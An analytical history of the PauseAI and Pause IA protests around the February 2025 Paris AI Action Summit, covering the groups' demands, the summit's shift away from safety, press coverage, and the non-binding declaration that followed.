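# The PauseAI and Pause IA protests at the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

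## Why PauseAI protested at AI summits

The AI Action Summit brought heads of state, company executives and researchers to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. Around the time of the Paris summit, the campaign group PauseAI and its French branch, Pause IA, protested in Paris and other cities. The series had begun with a focus on AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and extinction. The protesters objected that the French hosts had sidelined that subject.

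Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us* page. The group wants a halt to the training of more powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It wants governments to agree to this pause by treaty and set up an international agency to oversee it, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Maxime Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer, led Pause IA at the time of the Paris summit and later became chief executive of the international group, as PauseAI announced in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Da Rui and Fournes note at the start of an essay on movement-building that PauseAI US is a separate organisation with different leadership and a different approach.

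### The case for a summit

PauseAI was asking for a summit before any government had announced one. On 23 May 2023, its volunteers gathered outside Microsoft's Innovation Center in Brussels, and in its material for that day PauseAI (2023) called on governments, particularly the EU, to convene a meeting on the risks of AI. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic to build the most powerful systems. A company that slowed down for safety would lose ground, so PauseAI expected none of them to stop voluntarily and wanted governments to impose a pause. The same argument applies to governments. A country that pauses alone gives its rivals the lead, so each has a reason to wait for the others unless they all agree to stop at once.

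On its page about summits, PauseAI argues that an agreement to pause AI would be a treaty and that governments have to meet in person to negotiate treaties, so "the only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit". The page cites two precedents. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons and other substances that destroy the ozone layer, which has begun to recover. Under the 2001 Stockholm Convention, they banned or severely restricted long-lived poisons, including DDT and PCBs, after scientists warned that these travel far through air and water. Meindertsma has also pointed to the treaty ban on blinding laser weapons.

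The precedents show that governments can give up a useful technology together, but they are weaker evidence that a summit like Bletchley can produce a treaty. The diplomats who went to Montreal already had a framework convention, signed in Vienna two years earlier, and a mandate to negotiate under it. The Bletchley delegates had neither. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* says their meeting was meant to "kickstart a multilevel conversation on the risks". Both environmental treaties also cover chemicals that a laboratory can identify, whereas a pause would need an agreed definition of a system too powerful to train and a way to find out who was training one. A summit like Bletchley is at best a place where governments might decide to open treaty talks, which is roughly what PauseAI later asked of the Seoul summit.

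### Bletchley Park and the five weeks

Britain announced its AI summit on 7 June 2023, and PauseAI has presented this as close to a win. The group writes that its primary goal was to convince one government to organise such a summit, and that the announcement came "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest".

The dates don't support a five-week gap. The earliest entry on PauseAI's own list of past protests is a demonstration at Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May 2023, at most 19 days before the announcement on 7 June. A protest at OpenAI in San Francisco followed on 20 May. The group's own history counts Brussels as its first public action, 15 days before the announcement. Five weeks before the announcement was 3 May, closer to the group's founding than to any protest on the list. The Politico journalist who covered Brussels wrote on 24 May, in a piece reposted as *rag tag group*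 (2023), that PauseAI had launched a month before. The most likely explanation is a slip of memory.

A shorter gap between a protest and the summit announcement is weaker evidence of influence, because a government first has to conceive a summit, sound out allies and, in this case, time the announcement to coincide with a prime minister's visit to the White House. Two or three weeks is very little time for a street protest to have prompted all that, particularly one as small as the Brussels protest, which drew five people.

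The government's press release *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explained the decision by citing the G7 summit in Hiroshima the month before, the prime minister's meeting in May with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and a warning from dozens of experts the previous week that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons might. It did not mention protests, but this proves little, since governments seldom credit demonstrators. The list does show that Downing Street was under a lot of other pressure in the same few weeks, mostly from people with far better access than PauseAI had.

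A more basic problem is that the order of events does not establish cause. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 had alarmed many people by the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and by the time of the Brussels protest it had more than 27,000 signatures. That alarm is enough to explain both why Meindertsma founded a protest group and why a British prime minister wanted a summit, even if neither led to the other.

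The locations of the protests also don't suggest that they led to the summit. In Brussels, PauseAI asked the EU to hold a summit, but the EU did not call one. Its earlier London protest was outside a company. The first protest it lists at a British political site was in Parliament Square on 8 June, the day after the summit was announced. This doesn't rule out a marginal influence, but showing one would require an official who remembered the protests as a reason for the summit, or documents in which the plan changed after them.

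PauseAI was protesting more regularly by the time the AI summit at Bletchley Park opened on 1 November 2023. It had held an international protest on 21 October, and it protested at Bletchley Park on the first of the summit's two days. Only about 100 people were invited to the summit. The 28 countries attending, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged risks from the most capable models, including "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Britain announced an AI Safety Institute, a state body to study and test advanced models. Other countries then set up their own institutes, as Neuillé (2025) recounts in *From Safety To Action*. A few companies agreed to give governments early access to models for safety testing.

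Meindertsma considered the declaration a small first step and kept calling for binding treaties. That seems fair, since the governments had acknowledged the danger in writing but made no binding commitments.

### Thirteen countries before Seoul

For months PauseAI could not find out what the Seoul summit would cover. It heard only of a "virtual mini summit", and some ministers did not intend to take part. So on 13 May 2024, eight days before the summit opened, PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries, including the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. It said it wanted to persuade ministers to attend and to begin negotiating a treaty toward a pause. Meindertsma said the people going to Seoul had to realise that only they had the power to stop the race. In San Francisco, one placard told OpenAI's staff to quit their jobs.

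The Seoul summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted on 21 and 22 May, did not open treaty talks. Ministers from 27 countries signed a statement on safety, innovation and inclusivity. It is not known whether any of them attended because of the protests. Japan, South Korea and Canada launched or promised safety institutes.

Sixteen companies from the United States, China, France, Canada, South Korea and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the result that mattered most to the later argument over Paris. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks from its most advanced models, at what threshold a risk would become intolerable, and how it would stay below that threshold. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. On paper, this committed each company to a conditional pause, but the pledge was voluntary and the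 companies largely set the thresholds themselves. PauseAI responded that companies had ignored earlier voluntary commitments. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France, so Paris would be governments' first chance to check together, in public, whether the companies had kept their promises.

### How the Paris agenda changed

At Bletchley, France had offered to host the next full summit in November 2024. It later moved the date to February 2025 and changed the name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit". Anne Bouverot, the envoy President Emmanuel Macron had put in charge of preparations, was already using the new name and date on the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast on 19 July 2024. She gave no reason there for the delay, but she did explain the name. She said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from "being on the front foot". The word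 "action" was meant to show the public, after two summits, that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

The programme had five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust in AI. Sessions ran in parallel, so a delegate could miss that theme. The British agenda had included the risk of AI escaping human control, but the French one did not. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said there was currently no evidence of that risk.

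She defended the wider programme on the podcast, saying that the earlier summits had been conversations for "the happy few" and that on her travels she repeatedly heard from countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia that wanted computing power, data and training. She asked what a discussion of frontier models or red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) would mean to citizens around the world, and said she would rather talk about detecting cancers or changing education. The French Foreign Ministry's page *AI Action Summit* (2025) presented the event as building on Bletchley and Seoul, and listed its objectives as wide access to safe and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive governance. Some researchers outside government had wanted such a correction for a while, because they thought the attention to extinction had crowded out harms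 that were already happening, such as biased algorithms.

The organisers also had a commercial motive. Bouverot told French deputies on 5 February 2025 that they had tried to make the subject "plus concret" (more concrete) and had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). France had a company to promote, the model developer Mistral AI, and Neuillé recalls that France had joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen the rules of the EU's AI Act during its drafting.

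Before the summit, PauseAI complained that France had dropped "the all-important 'Safety' focus" and judged it increasingly unlikely that the meeting would lead to the international rules it wanted. It also criticised Bouverot, calling her "AI-sceptic" and dismissive of "alarmist discourse". By its account, she had compared AI to calculators and worries about AI safety to the Y2K scare, the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. PauseAI also wondered whether two safety meetings in San Francisco in November 2024, one called by the American government and one by the British safety institute, were a sign that officials elsewhere were disappointed with France, but it offered no evidence beyond the timing.

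The label "AI-sceptic" fits Bouverot poorly, as she has a doctorate in the field and was trying to spread the technology faster. She doubted warnings of catastrophe but did not wholly dismiss them. The French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* quotes her as wanting "everything we can to mitigate the risks" alongside everything to help AI develop well. France also announced a safety institute a week before the summit. Bouverot agreed with the protesters that voluntary commitments go unchecked. When her podcast host remarked that a voluntary commitment "basically means no one's checking", she replied, "you're right". But PauseAI wanted a treaty that would stop the training of more powerful models, while she wanted technical standards and open publication of how each company measured up.

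The programme fell short by that test. In July 2024 she had said there should be no further voluntary commitments but that the summit "should take stock of what has been agreed". The companies that made commitments in Seoul owed their frameworks by the Paris summit, and reviewing them would have taken France little effort. Yet the programme included no follow-up from those companies, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. This omission is much better evidence for PauseAI's complaint than anything about calculators. A broader agenda is defensible, but it is hard to explain why the summit set aside no time to check the one set of promises that had fallen due.

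Not everyone worried about AI safety thought protest was the right response. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had called for a pause in 2023, addressed its recommendations to Macron and Bouverot on 6 February and opened by thanking them for emphasising action. It still hoped to be heard at the summit. PauseAI had less to lose by being rude, and its demand did not fit any theme on the programme.

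The February protests also came too late to change the summit's programme. In July 2024 Bouverot had said the preparations were in "the consultative phase", with her team travelling to collect ideas. From that summer, more than 800 people from governments, companies, universities and non-governmental organisations took part in working groups on the themes. When a deputy asked about the wording of one round table on 5 February 2025, Bouverot answered that the organisers had chosen the titles well over two weeks earlier.

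## How the February 2025 protests were organised and carried out

On 17 January 2025, 24 days before the AI Action Summit opened, PauseAI launched a petition about the summit's programme. The same day, an organiser in Copenhagen invited people to a protest there. PauseAI's call to supporters around the world, *Next International Protest*, set the dates as 7 to 11 February, from the Friday before the summit to its last day. Each local group could therefore choose between the weekend, when more people are free, and the two days when the delegates were meeting.

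### Three requests and a petition

In the call, PauseAI complained that the organisers had given AI safety very little time, and asked them and the government delegates to make it the focus of the summit. It asked governments to work together on treaties and regulations to reduce "serious and existential risks from AI" and restrain the companies racing to build more capable systems. It also asked them to plan international bodies to enforce those rules, and to share and review what each country could do at home.

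PauseAI did not include a pause among these requests and mentioned one only at the end of the call, when describing itself. Leaving it out made some sense, since delegates without a mandate to negotiate a halt could still have agreed to start work on a treaty. But the looser wording made it harder to tell whether the requests had been met. A licensing scheme or a testing standard might count as regulation that reduces serious risks, and governments had already been discussing AI with each other since the Bletchley Park summit.

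PauseAI's petition, *Make AI Safety the Focus at the Paris AI Action Summit!*, asked for at least one session on treaties, at least one on the bodies that would enforce them, and help for delegates to exchange good practice. Anyone could check the programme to see whether the organisers had included the sessions. The petition asked for much less than its title suggests, because two sessions would hardly have made safety the focus of a two-day summit.

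Anne Bouverot's team could easily have granted the petition's request in the summer of 2024. By January it was probably too late, because the summit organisers had settled the round-table titles no later than a few days after the petition's launch.

The petition page names President Macron as the decision-maker. The petition had 1,141 signatures in May 2026, but there is no record of how many it had when the summit opened, or of anyone delivering it. PauseAI also used it to recruit. On 4 February, Vinje (2025), in *Thanks for supporting our petition that AI-safety should be the focus*, pointed signatories to their nearest protest and invited them to join the group's online community.

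### Eighteen places

PauseAI listed protests in 18 places in 16 countries. Twelve were in Europe: Paris, London, Berlin, Brussels, Zürich, Prague, Milan, Stockholm, Copenhagen and three towns in Norway. The others were in New York, Victoria in Canada, Melbourne, and the African capitals Kinshasa, Brazzaville and N'Djaména. The list did not yet give details for Zürich and Milan.

The list of cities probably reflects where PauseAI had willing volunteers more than which governments mattered most. Anyone who wanted to add a city could write to the protest team on Discord, the chat service the group used. Norway had three entries, while China and India, the summit's co-chair, had none. San Francisco, where activists had protested before the Seoul summit, was also missing.

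Local organisers recruited through event pages, many on the events site Luma, and often reused one another's text. On both the New York and Stockholm pages, organisers said they aimed to persuade a handful of powerful people in Paris to act as "the adults in the room" and vote for international enforcement of AI safety. This was a misunderstanding of how such a summit works, since governments negotiate a statement and then decide whether to sign it, rather than voting on binding rules.

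Most of the surviving records from these places are invitations, which show what organisers intended but very little about what happened. The few numbers are easy to misread. The "13 Went" on the Melbourne event's Luma page is a count of registrations, because Luma labels the people on a guest list as having attended once the event's date has passed. Some of them may have stayed at home, and other people may have turned up without registering. PauseAI has since acknowledged that it could not track participation in its campaigns until it adopted a new tool, after a change of leadership in December 2025.

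Melbourne's protest is among the better documented. *'Most Dangerous Technology Ever'* (Swan, 2025) previewed it in the newspaper The Age on 7 February. The organisers had scheduled it for 2pm on Saturday 8 February at the State Library. They told Swan that a dozen supporters had registered and that they hoped for more. An advertisement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people already worry about AI, drew no acceptances and one "maybe".

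PauseAI Australia's *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia (by PauseAI)* called on the Australian government to argue for safety in Paris, although Ed Husic, the responsible minister, was sending officials instead of going himself. It also accused the summit's organisers, without offering evidence, of having "succumbed to lobbying pressures". Michael Huang, a supporter, told Swan that the protesters wanted AI safety to become a mainstream policy topic. Mark Brown, a co-organiser, said the protest should at least amplify the discussion. A protest of a dozen people can do that if it gets press coverage, and a newspaper wrote about this one before it took place.

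In New York the organisers spread their effort over three days. PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* invited people to the Puck Building in Manhattan and had separate sign-ups for Monday and Tuesday. Reporters and passers-by would have had three chances to notice the protesters, but a small group split over three days may look very small on each. The New York page opens with existing harms, including deepfakes, discrimination, autonomous weapons and environmental damage. PauseAI's *International Paris AI Summit Protest for AI Safety (Stockholm, Sweden)* has a similar list, without weapons or the environment, and goes on to include "total human annihilation".

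The Copenhagen organiser took more trouble over participants' comfort. *2 PauseAI Copenhagen Protest* (2025) promises everyone who replied a printed sign on a wooden backing, probably hot drinks, and dinner afterwards paid for by PauseAI Danmark. The organiser also planned to invite a documentary maker. These were sensible plans for a small winter protest, since dinner gives strangers a reason to come back and a film can reach people who did not see the protest.

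The organisers in Victoria also planned an event that would work with few people. *International Paris AI Summit Protest (Victoria, Canada)* lists an information session with pizza and sign-making at 3pm, a group photograph at 4pm, and a silent candlelit vigil at the end. The vigil was open to people afraid of climate disaster, war, capitalism, communism, asteroids or aliens. This may have been kind, but a passer-by would have had trouble telling what the organisers wanted from the delegates in Paris.

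The demands were also broader in some places than in others. Swan reported that the protesters wanted a treaty to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then almost two years old. In Brazzaville, Mianguila's *Manifestation Sur L'intelligence Artificielle À Brazzaville Par Rapport Avec Le Sommet D'action* called for an immediate suspension of AI development until there were solid safety guarantees, with no exception for weaker systems. Sixteen people registered for that protest, at the city's Alphonse Massamba-Debat stadium, more than registered in Melbourne.

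London campaigners also asked for a pause treaty. In the week of the summit, one of them told Westminster Extra, in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*, that Britain should lead on safety because it had the largest AI safety institute in the world. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not go to Paris. Across the protests, some campaigners asked for two conference sessions, some for a treaty on the most powerful models, and others for an end to all AI development until someone could prove it safe.

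### Pause IA in Paris

Paris was first on PauseAI's list of protest cities, and a demonstration probably took place there, since the summit was in France, where PauseAI's branch was growing quickly. But there is no known record of its exact location, date, crowd size, speakers or slogans. In its call for protests, PauseAI gave only the city's name, and no Paris event page like those for Melbourne and New York has been found.

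A newspaper report may well exist. In late 2025 PauseAI wrote that French publications had covered the branch's protests in about 30 articles, but it did not say which protests. Maxime Fournes had joined the movement in November 2023, so the total could cover two years of activity. Until someone finds a dated report or photograph, there is no sound basis for estimating the size of the Paris crowd or describing what it did.

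Much more is known about Pause IA's plans for an indoor event. Its *Presentation Document* describes a day of talks and debates on 8 or 9 February, from 9:30 to 17:30, under the working title "Solutions Forum for Human-Compatible AI". Fournes and Gilles Bréda were the contacts. Pause IA planned lectures on governance, round tables, audience questions, an exhibition with stands and posters, and a competition for young researchers. It would also present its own proposal for an international treaty. It wanted politicians, officials, researchers, specialist journalists, students and members of the public to attend.

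Pause IA's conference proposal was much more conciliatory than PauseAI's protest call. PauseAI told the summit's organisers that they had made a mistake, while Pause IA offered a "constructive dialogue space" and hoped to influence the summit "positively". Neither the working title nor the three requests used the word "pause". The two approaches can support each other, since a demonstration may get an official's attention and a conference gives that official a respectable way to engage. But they also compete for the same volunteers, and Pause IA proposed a full-day conference within the five-day window for the protests.

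The forum's timing was also a problem. Pause IA expected it to produce, among other things, concrete proposals for the summit, but these would have been ready only one or two days before the opening. Delegations usually settle their positions before they arrive at such a meeting, and Westminster Extra reported that a draft of the final statement had already leaked the week before. A forum in autumn 2024 would have had a better chance of influencing the official preparations, though one in February could still have attracted journalists who were in Paris for the summit.

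Pause IA expected the forum to attract more than 200 participants, at least ten partner organisations and "significant media coverage". These were targets in a document written to attract partners, before Pause IA had confirmed an auditorium or settled on the day. There is no known record that the forum took place. Pause IA planned to film the talks, and a filmed conference of that size would normally leave a programme or a recording, so the lack of any record is some evidence that it did not happen on that scale. A smaller event, or one under a different title, could more easily have gone unnoticed.

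PauseAI later credited its French branch with running the largest French-speaking AI safety conference to date, but gave no venue or attendance figure and dated it only to between 2023 and 2025. The claim therefore does not confirm that the February forum took place. It could also refer to talks by Fournes and Jérémy Perret that PauseAI announced for 11 December 2025 in Paris, or to another event. The December talks were part of a three-day AI conference at which PauseAI said it would "have a presence", which suggests it was taking part in someone else's conference rather than running its own.

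### The other opposition in Paris

Pause IA was one of several groups in Paris that objected to the summit, and most of the others had little interest in whether AI might one day escape human control. On the morning of Friday 7 February, students from the Assemblée Générale Anti-Industrielle Parisienne (AGAIP), an anti-industrial group, blocked a building of the EHESS, a graduate school of social sciences, on the Condorcet campus. The group said in a press release (AGAIP, 2025) that they wanted to get classes celebrating technological development cancelled and to start a debate with the students there. It objected to the energy that data centres use and to the 35 sites the French state had offered for building them. It demanded an end to industrial development itself, not only to AI.

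The same day, a coalition of French civil society organisations launched under the name Hiatus, which resembles "pause" but was meant differently. *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde !* (jmfouquer, 2025) reproduces part of the coalition's manifesto, which opposes the mass deployment of AI in public services, workplaces and homes. The coalition accused the government of subordinating public policy to the technology industry, and pointed to AI's harm to people and the environment.

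Hiatus also rejected the idea that AI is bound to bring progress as long as certain risks are managed. In this it differs somewhat from PauseAI. Proof that AI is safe would remove PauseAI's main objection, but would do little to satisfy someone who objects to a job centre replacing its staff with a chatbot.

Such objections dominated the counter-summit at the Théâtre de la Concorde on the afternoon of 10 February, less than a kilometre from the official meeting at the Grand Palais. Éric Sadin, a philosopher of digital technology, conceived it, and the journalists' union SNJ helped to organise it. The organisers called it "Pour un humanisme de notre temps" (for a humanism of our time). Nouvel Hay's advance notice, *Un contre-sommet de l'I.A* (2025), announced about twenty speakers, including teachers, translators, actors and dubbing artists, and the attendance of Anne Hidalgo, the mayor of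 Paris. Nineteen artists' and authors' organisations backed the event in a joint statement, Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025), which condemned the plundering of creative works and the growing insecurity of workers.

VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) confirms that this event took place and quotes several of the speakers, though it does not mention Hidalgo. Sandrine Larizza, a union representative at France Travail, the state employment service, said that generative AI was now answering unemployed people's emails in place of staff. Marie Vairon, who leads a postal workers' union, described a bot at La Banque Postale that handles some 300,000 calls a month, and said the results of a scheduling tool at the post office were "not conclusive". Stéphanie de Vanssay of the teachers' union UNSA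 was less hostile. She said students were using AI whether teachers liked it or not, so schools urgently had to explain how and why to use it.

The speakers had an advantage over Pause IA because they could tell a reporter what AI was already doing to their own work. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, had told Swan a few days earlier that abstract, invisible dangers don't seem to alarm people as much as they should. A pause would not have helped these speakers much, since it would stop companies from training more powerful models but leave the bank's phone bot in place. Nor would more staff at France Travail slow the race between AI companies.

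There is no record of Pause IA cooperating with the other groups. It did not sign the artists' statement, and AGAIP's press release quoted Hiatus approvingly but did not mention Pause IA. The student group also called a rally outside the Grand Palais for 2pm on Sunday 9 February, one of the two days Pause IA had considered for its forum. An alliance with AGAIP would have been awkward for Pause IA, which hoped to have officials in its audience, because AGAIP wanted to fight "industrialists" with unbending determination. The unions would have been easier partners. PauseAI's New York organisers were already warning about deepfakes and discrimination, and Pause IA was looking for at least ten organisations to share its platform.

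## Judging the result: the press and the summit's decisions

The February protests should be judged on four counts: how much coverage they got, how accurately it conveyed their message, whether the protesters reached anyone involved in the summit, and whether governments agreed to anything different as a result. These are separate questions because a protest can get into the newspapers without readers learning what it was for, and officials can understand a demand and still ignore it.

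### What the press reported

Westminster Extra, a local newspaper, did not cover the London protest until 14 February, three days after the summit had ended. Around 20 people had met in Parliament Square on Sunday 9 February. The paper printed their photograph and quoted Joseph Miller, a co-host, who complained that governments were "racing ahead with no consent from society". It correctly reported the main demand, a temporary stop to the development of advanced systems through an "AI Pause Treaty".

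Swan's Melbourne preview had better timing and a bigger audience, since it ran in the Sydney Morning Herald three days before the summit opened. Swan quoted Joep Meindertsma and two local campaigners, set out the proposed treaty, and gave Meindertsma's reason for wanting governments to act together. But PauseAI's message came through inconsistently. Swan wrote in the opening sentence that the protesters were campaigning against "harmful uses of AI", whereas PauseAI objects to the training of more powerful models, whatever people use them for. Michael Huang, one of the campaigners, asked for regulation and more research, and for a global moratorium if nobody could make the technology safe, whereas PauseAI wants the halt first.

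Pause IA left no known account of a demonstration in Paris, but Africanews (2025) reported that a small group with banners gathered at the Place de la Bastille on 10 February, the summit's first day. It quoted Maxime Fournes calling for a treaty between the United States and China to halt AI development. He said the campaigners were not telling people to stop using AI and were going after "the people who are creating these weapons of mass destruction". Africanews called him only "head of the collective" and did not name Pause IA, so interested readers would have had trouble finding the group.

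Africanews then wrote that Beyond Fossil Fuels, a climate campaign, had organised the demonstration, with black heart-shaped balloons and a banner telling technology companies to dump fossil fuels. Africanews had probably merged two protests. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Citizens expose Big Tech's toxic 'love affair'* (2025) describes a Valentine's-themed photo action that morning, with about a dozen people and the same banner and balloons. The mix-up makes the Bastille location slightly uncertain, and it must have left some readers thinking that Fournes was a climate campaigner.

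All three articles mentioned a treaty to halt AI development. This was accurate but slightly odd, because PauseAI had left a pause out of its three requests to the summit. None of the articles mentioned the two conference sessions in the petition or the exchange of good practice between governments. PauseAI may have softened its requests to make them easier for delegates to accept, but people who read only these articles would not have learned of the softer version.

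There may well be more coverage. PauseAI's *Press Materials & Media Coverage* labels only the Westminster Extra article as covering the February 2025 protests, but it omits Swan's article and the Africanews report, so it is incomplete. It also lists no French newspaper article dated 2025, which is only weak evidence that French newspapers did not cover the protests, because PauseAI has mentioned undated French articles elsewhere.

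The same page lists seven outlets, including Bloomberg, for one protest at OpenAI in February 2024. PauseAI may have kept better records that year, but editors also had many other stories to choose from during the summit, including some about other opponents of AI. *France*, an article on the German technology news site Heise, covered the Hiatus coalition and its call for "a drastic limitation" of the technology's use.

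*I Met the 'Godfathers of AI' in Paris* (Hurst, 2025), a Guardian column, brought an idea close to a pause to a much larger readership, though it did not mention the protests. Hurst reported on a conference held just before the summit, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark favoured a moratorium on the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Russell pointed out that biologists had agreed not to pursue human cloning when it came within reach. Hurst also heard from younger researchers who wanted AI's present damage to the climate and to democracy to get equal attention.

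### Contact with decision-makers

There is no record of a delegate or a summit organiser meeting the protesters. Most of them protested in places where they could not have met one. PauseAI NYC appealed to the delegates from Manhattan, and the London group stood outside Parliament on a Sunday, when MPs were not sitting.

Other campaigners got closer to the summit. A group of environmental organisations planned to hand the organisers a letter and to speak at the summit's Forum on Sustainable AI on 11 February, according to the Green Web Foundation. Ten civil society organisations also had seats in the summit's working group on AI governance, alongside 29 states, six international organisations and seven technology companies. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, says that it met for seven months. A member organisation could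 raise the question of an enforcement body long before anyone had drafted a declaration. It might not have persuaded the 29 states, but it would at least have received an answer.

### The declaration and the three requests

The governments set out their conclusions in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a short, non-binding text. *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of signatories at 61 countries and regional blocs. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) lists 60: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

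PauseAI had asked governments to work together on treaties and regulations against serious and existential risks, but the signatories promised neither. They saw a need for "a global reflection" on many subjects, including safety, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. In the one paragraph on safety, they commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity" from things like disinformation, and they did not mention loss of control.

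Amnesty International, a far larger organisation than PauseAI, also called for binding and enforceable regulation, on human rights grounds, in *Global/France* (2025), and did not get it either. Table.Media's *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) noted on the opening day that new rules were not on the agenda.

The declaration comes closest to the request for international bodies to enforce such rules when it commits to starting a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, neither of which can inspect a company or stop a training run. Governments had already agreed to both the dialogue and the panel at the United Nations, in the Global Digital Compact.

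Of PauseAI's requests, the summit came closest to meeting the one that countries share and review good practice. The signatories agreed to a network of observatories on AI and jobs, and welcomed another on AI's energy use. They also promised to continue work on transparency. Governments will therefore share information mostly about employment and electricity, and they set up nothing new for the risks PauseAI had in mind.

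### Why two governments refused to sign

Britain's refusal to sign the declaration might look like a small success for the campaigners in Parliament Square. Caroli reports that a government spokesperson said the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. PauseAI also thought the summit was weak on governance. The Future of Life Institute, which found the declaration vague and unambitious, had gone further and called on countries not to sign it.

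Observers disagreed about what Britain's refusal to sign meant. In their RUSI commentary, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet thought it could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) took the opposite view. Full Fact's reading fits somewhat better with what followed, since within days Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Either way, refusing to sign a weak statement did not commit Britain to a stronger one.

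The United States had the opposite objection. It gave no immediate reason, Reuters reported, but according to Caroli it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, as quoted in The Standard's *Vance puts Europe China on notice over AI regulation*. His speech was worse news for PauseAI than the American refusal to sign, because any treaty the group would accept needs American consent.

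### Macron's call to accelerate

The French president also wanted to move quickly. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, his speech at the end of the first day, Macron (2025) announced €109 billion of private investment in France from French and foreign sources, much of it for data centres. He said France had plenty of nuclear electricity to run them. He told the investors, "Let's rush," and promised to speed up permits with the methods used to rebuild Notre-Dame after the fire.

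This was close to the opposite of what PauseAI wanted, since more computing power makes it easier to train larger models. Macron left regulation for the heads of government to discuss the next day. He probably wasn't speaking for the French public. *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, published later by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, contrasted his promise to accelerate with a survey in which only 8% of French people wanted to accelerate AI. Large majorities across the political spectrum supported international red lines and compulsory independent audits.

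### The argument over a broader summit

Specialists made many of the same complaints as the protesters, with more evidence. Caroli adds that many of the companies had prepared the frameworks they pledged in Seoul, but none presented one at the summit, and they used the stage to launch products instead. Campos and Touzet also criticised the organisers for sidelining the International AI Safety Report, in which about 100 scientists had summarised the evidence on AI's risks. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

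Caroli writes that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. This slightly overstates it, since the declaration has a paragraph on safety, but she is right that the subject had become marginal. Some of the hundred or so side events dealt with loss of control, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had coordinated the safety report, seemed to attend all of them.

There is still a good case for the wider programme. Seven months before the summit, Pouget (2024), in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, observed that France was already giving less priority to misuse and loss of control, and saw an opportunity in this if Paris sharpened its alternative. France brought in people from more than 100 countries and got some results on subjects that earlier summits had neglected. The French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial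 Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) announced a coalition of 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, criticised the event's promises and parties, but thought that the sustainability of AI itself had entered international politics for good.

These results explain why a summit might cover more than safety, but not why it had to give safety less attention to do so, particularly at an event with four days of preliminary activities. Campos and Touzet mention a proposal from Oxford to run future summits in two tracks, one for governing the most advanced models and one for using AI in the public interest. PauseAI could have asked for that without telling the other delegates that their subjects mattered less.

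### What the protests could still have changed

The leaked draft and official papers show that the text of the declaration was nearly finished before the protests began. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), all the member states had voted by 7.09pm on Thursday 6 February for the European Commission to endorse the statement on the EU's behalf. PauseAI's protests were due to begin the next day.

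The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains the version circulated on 7 February. Its paragraph on safety matches the one governments published on 11 February word for word, so the protests did not change that paragraph. Diplomats could still alter the text in those four days, because one sentence on governance did change. The earlier version said that participants had "worked towards a mapping" of existing areas of AI governance, while the final version said only that they took note of discussions in other forums. It is not known who wanted the change, and it did not advance PauseAI's requests.

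A protest that week had a better chance of influencing decisions that were still open, and Britain's may have been one of them. Keir Starmer's spokesperson said on the last day of the summit that discussions were continuing, so the London protest came before the government announced its final decision. But only the timing connects the two. A protest could also have changed what reporters asked at press conferences, or what a minister had to explain on returning home.

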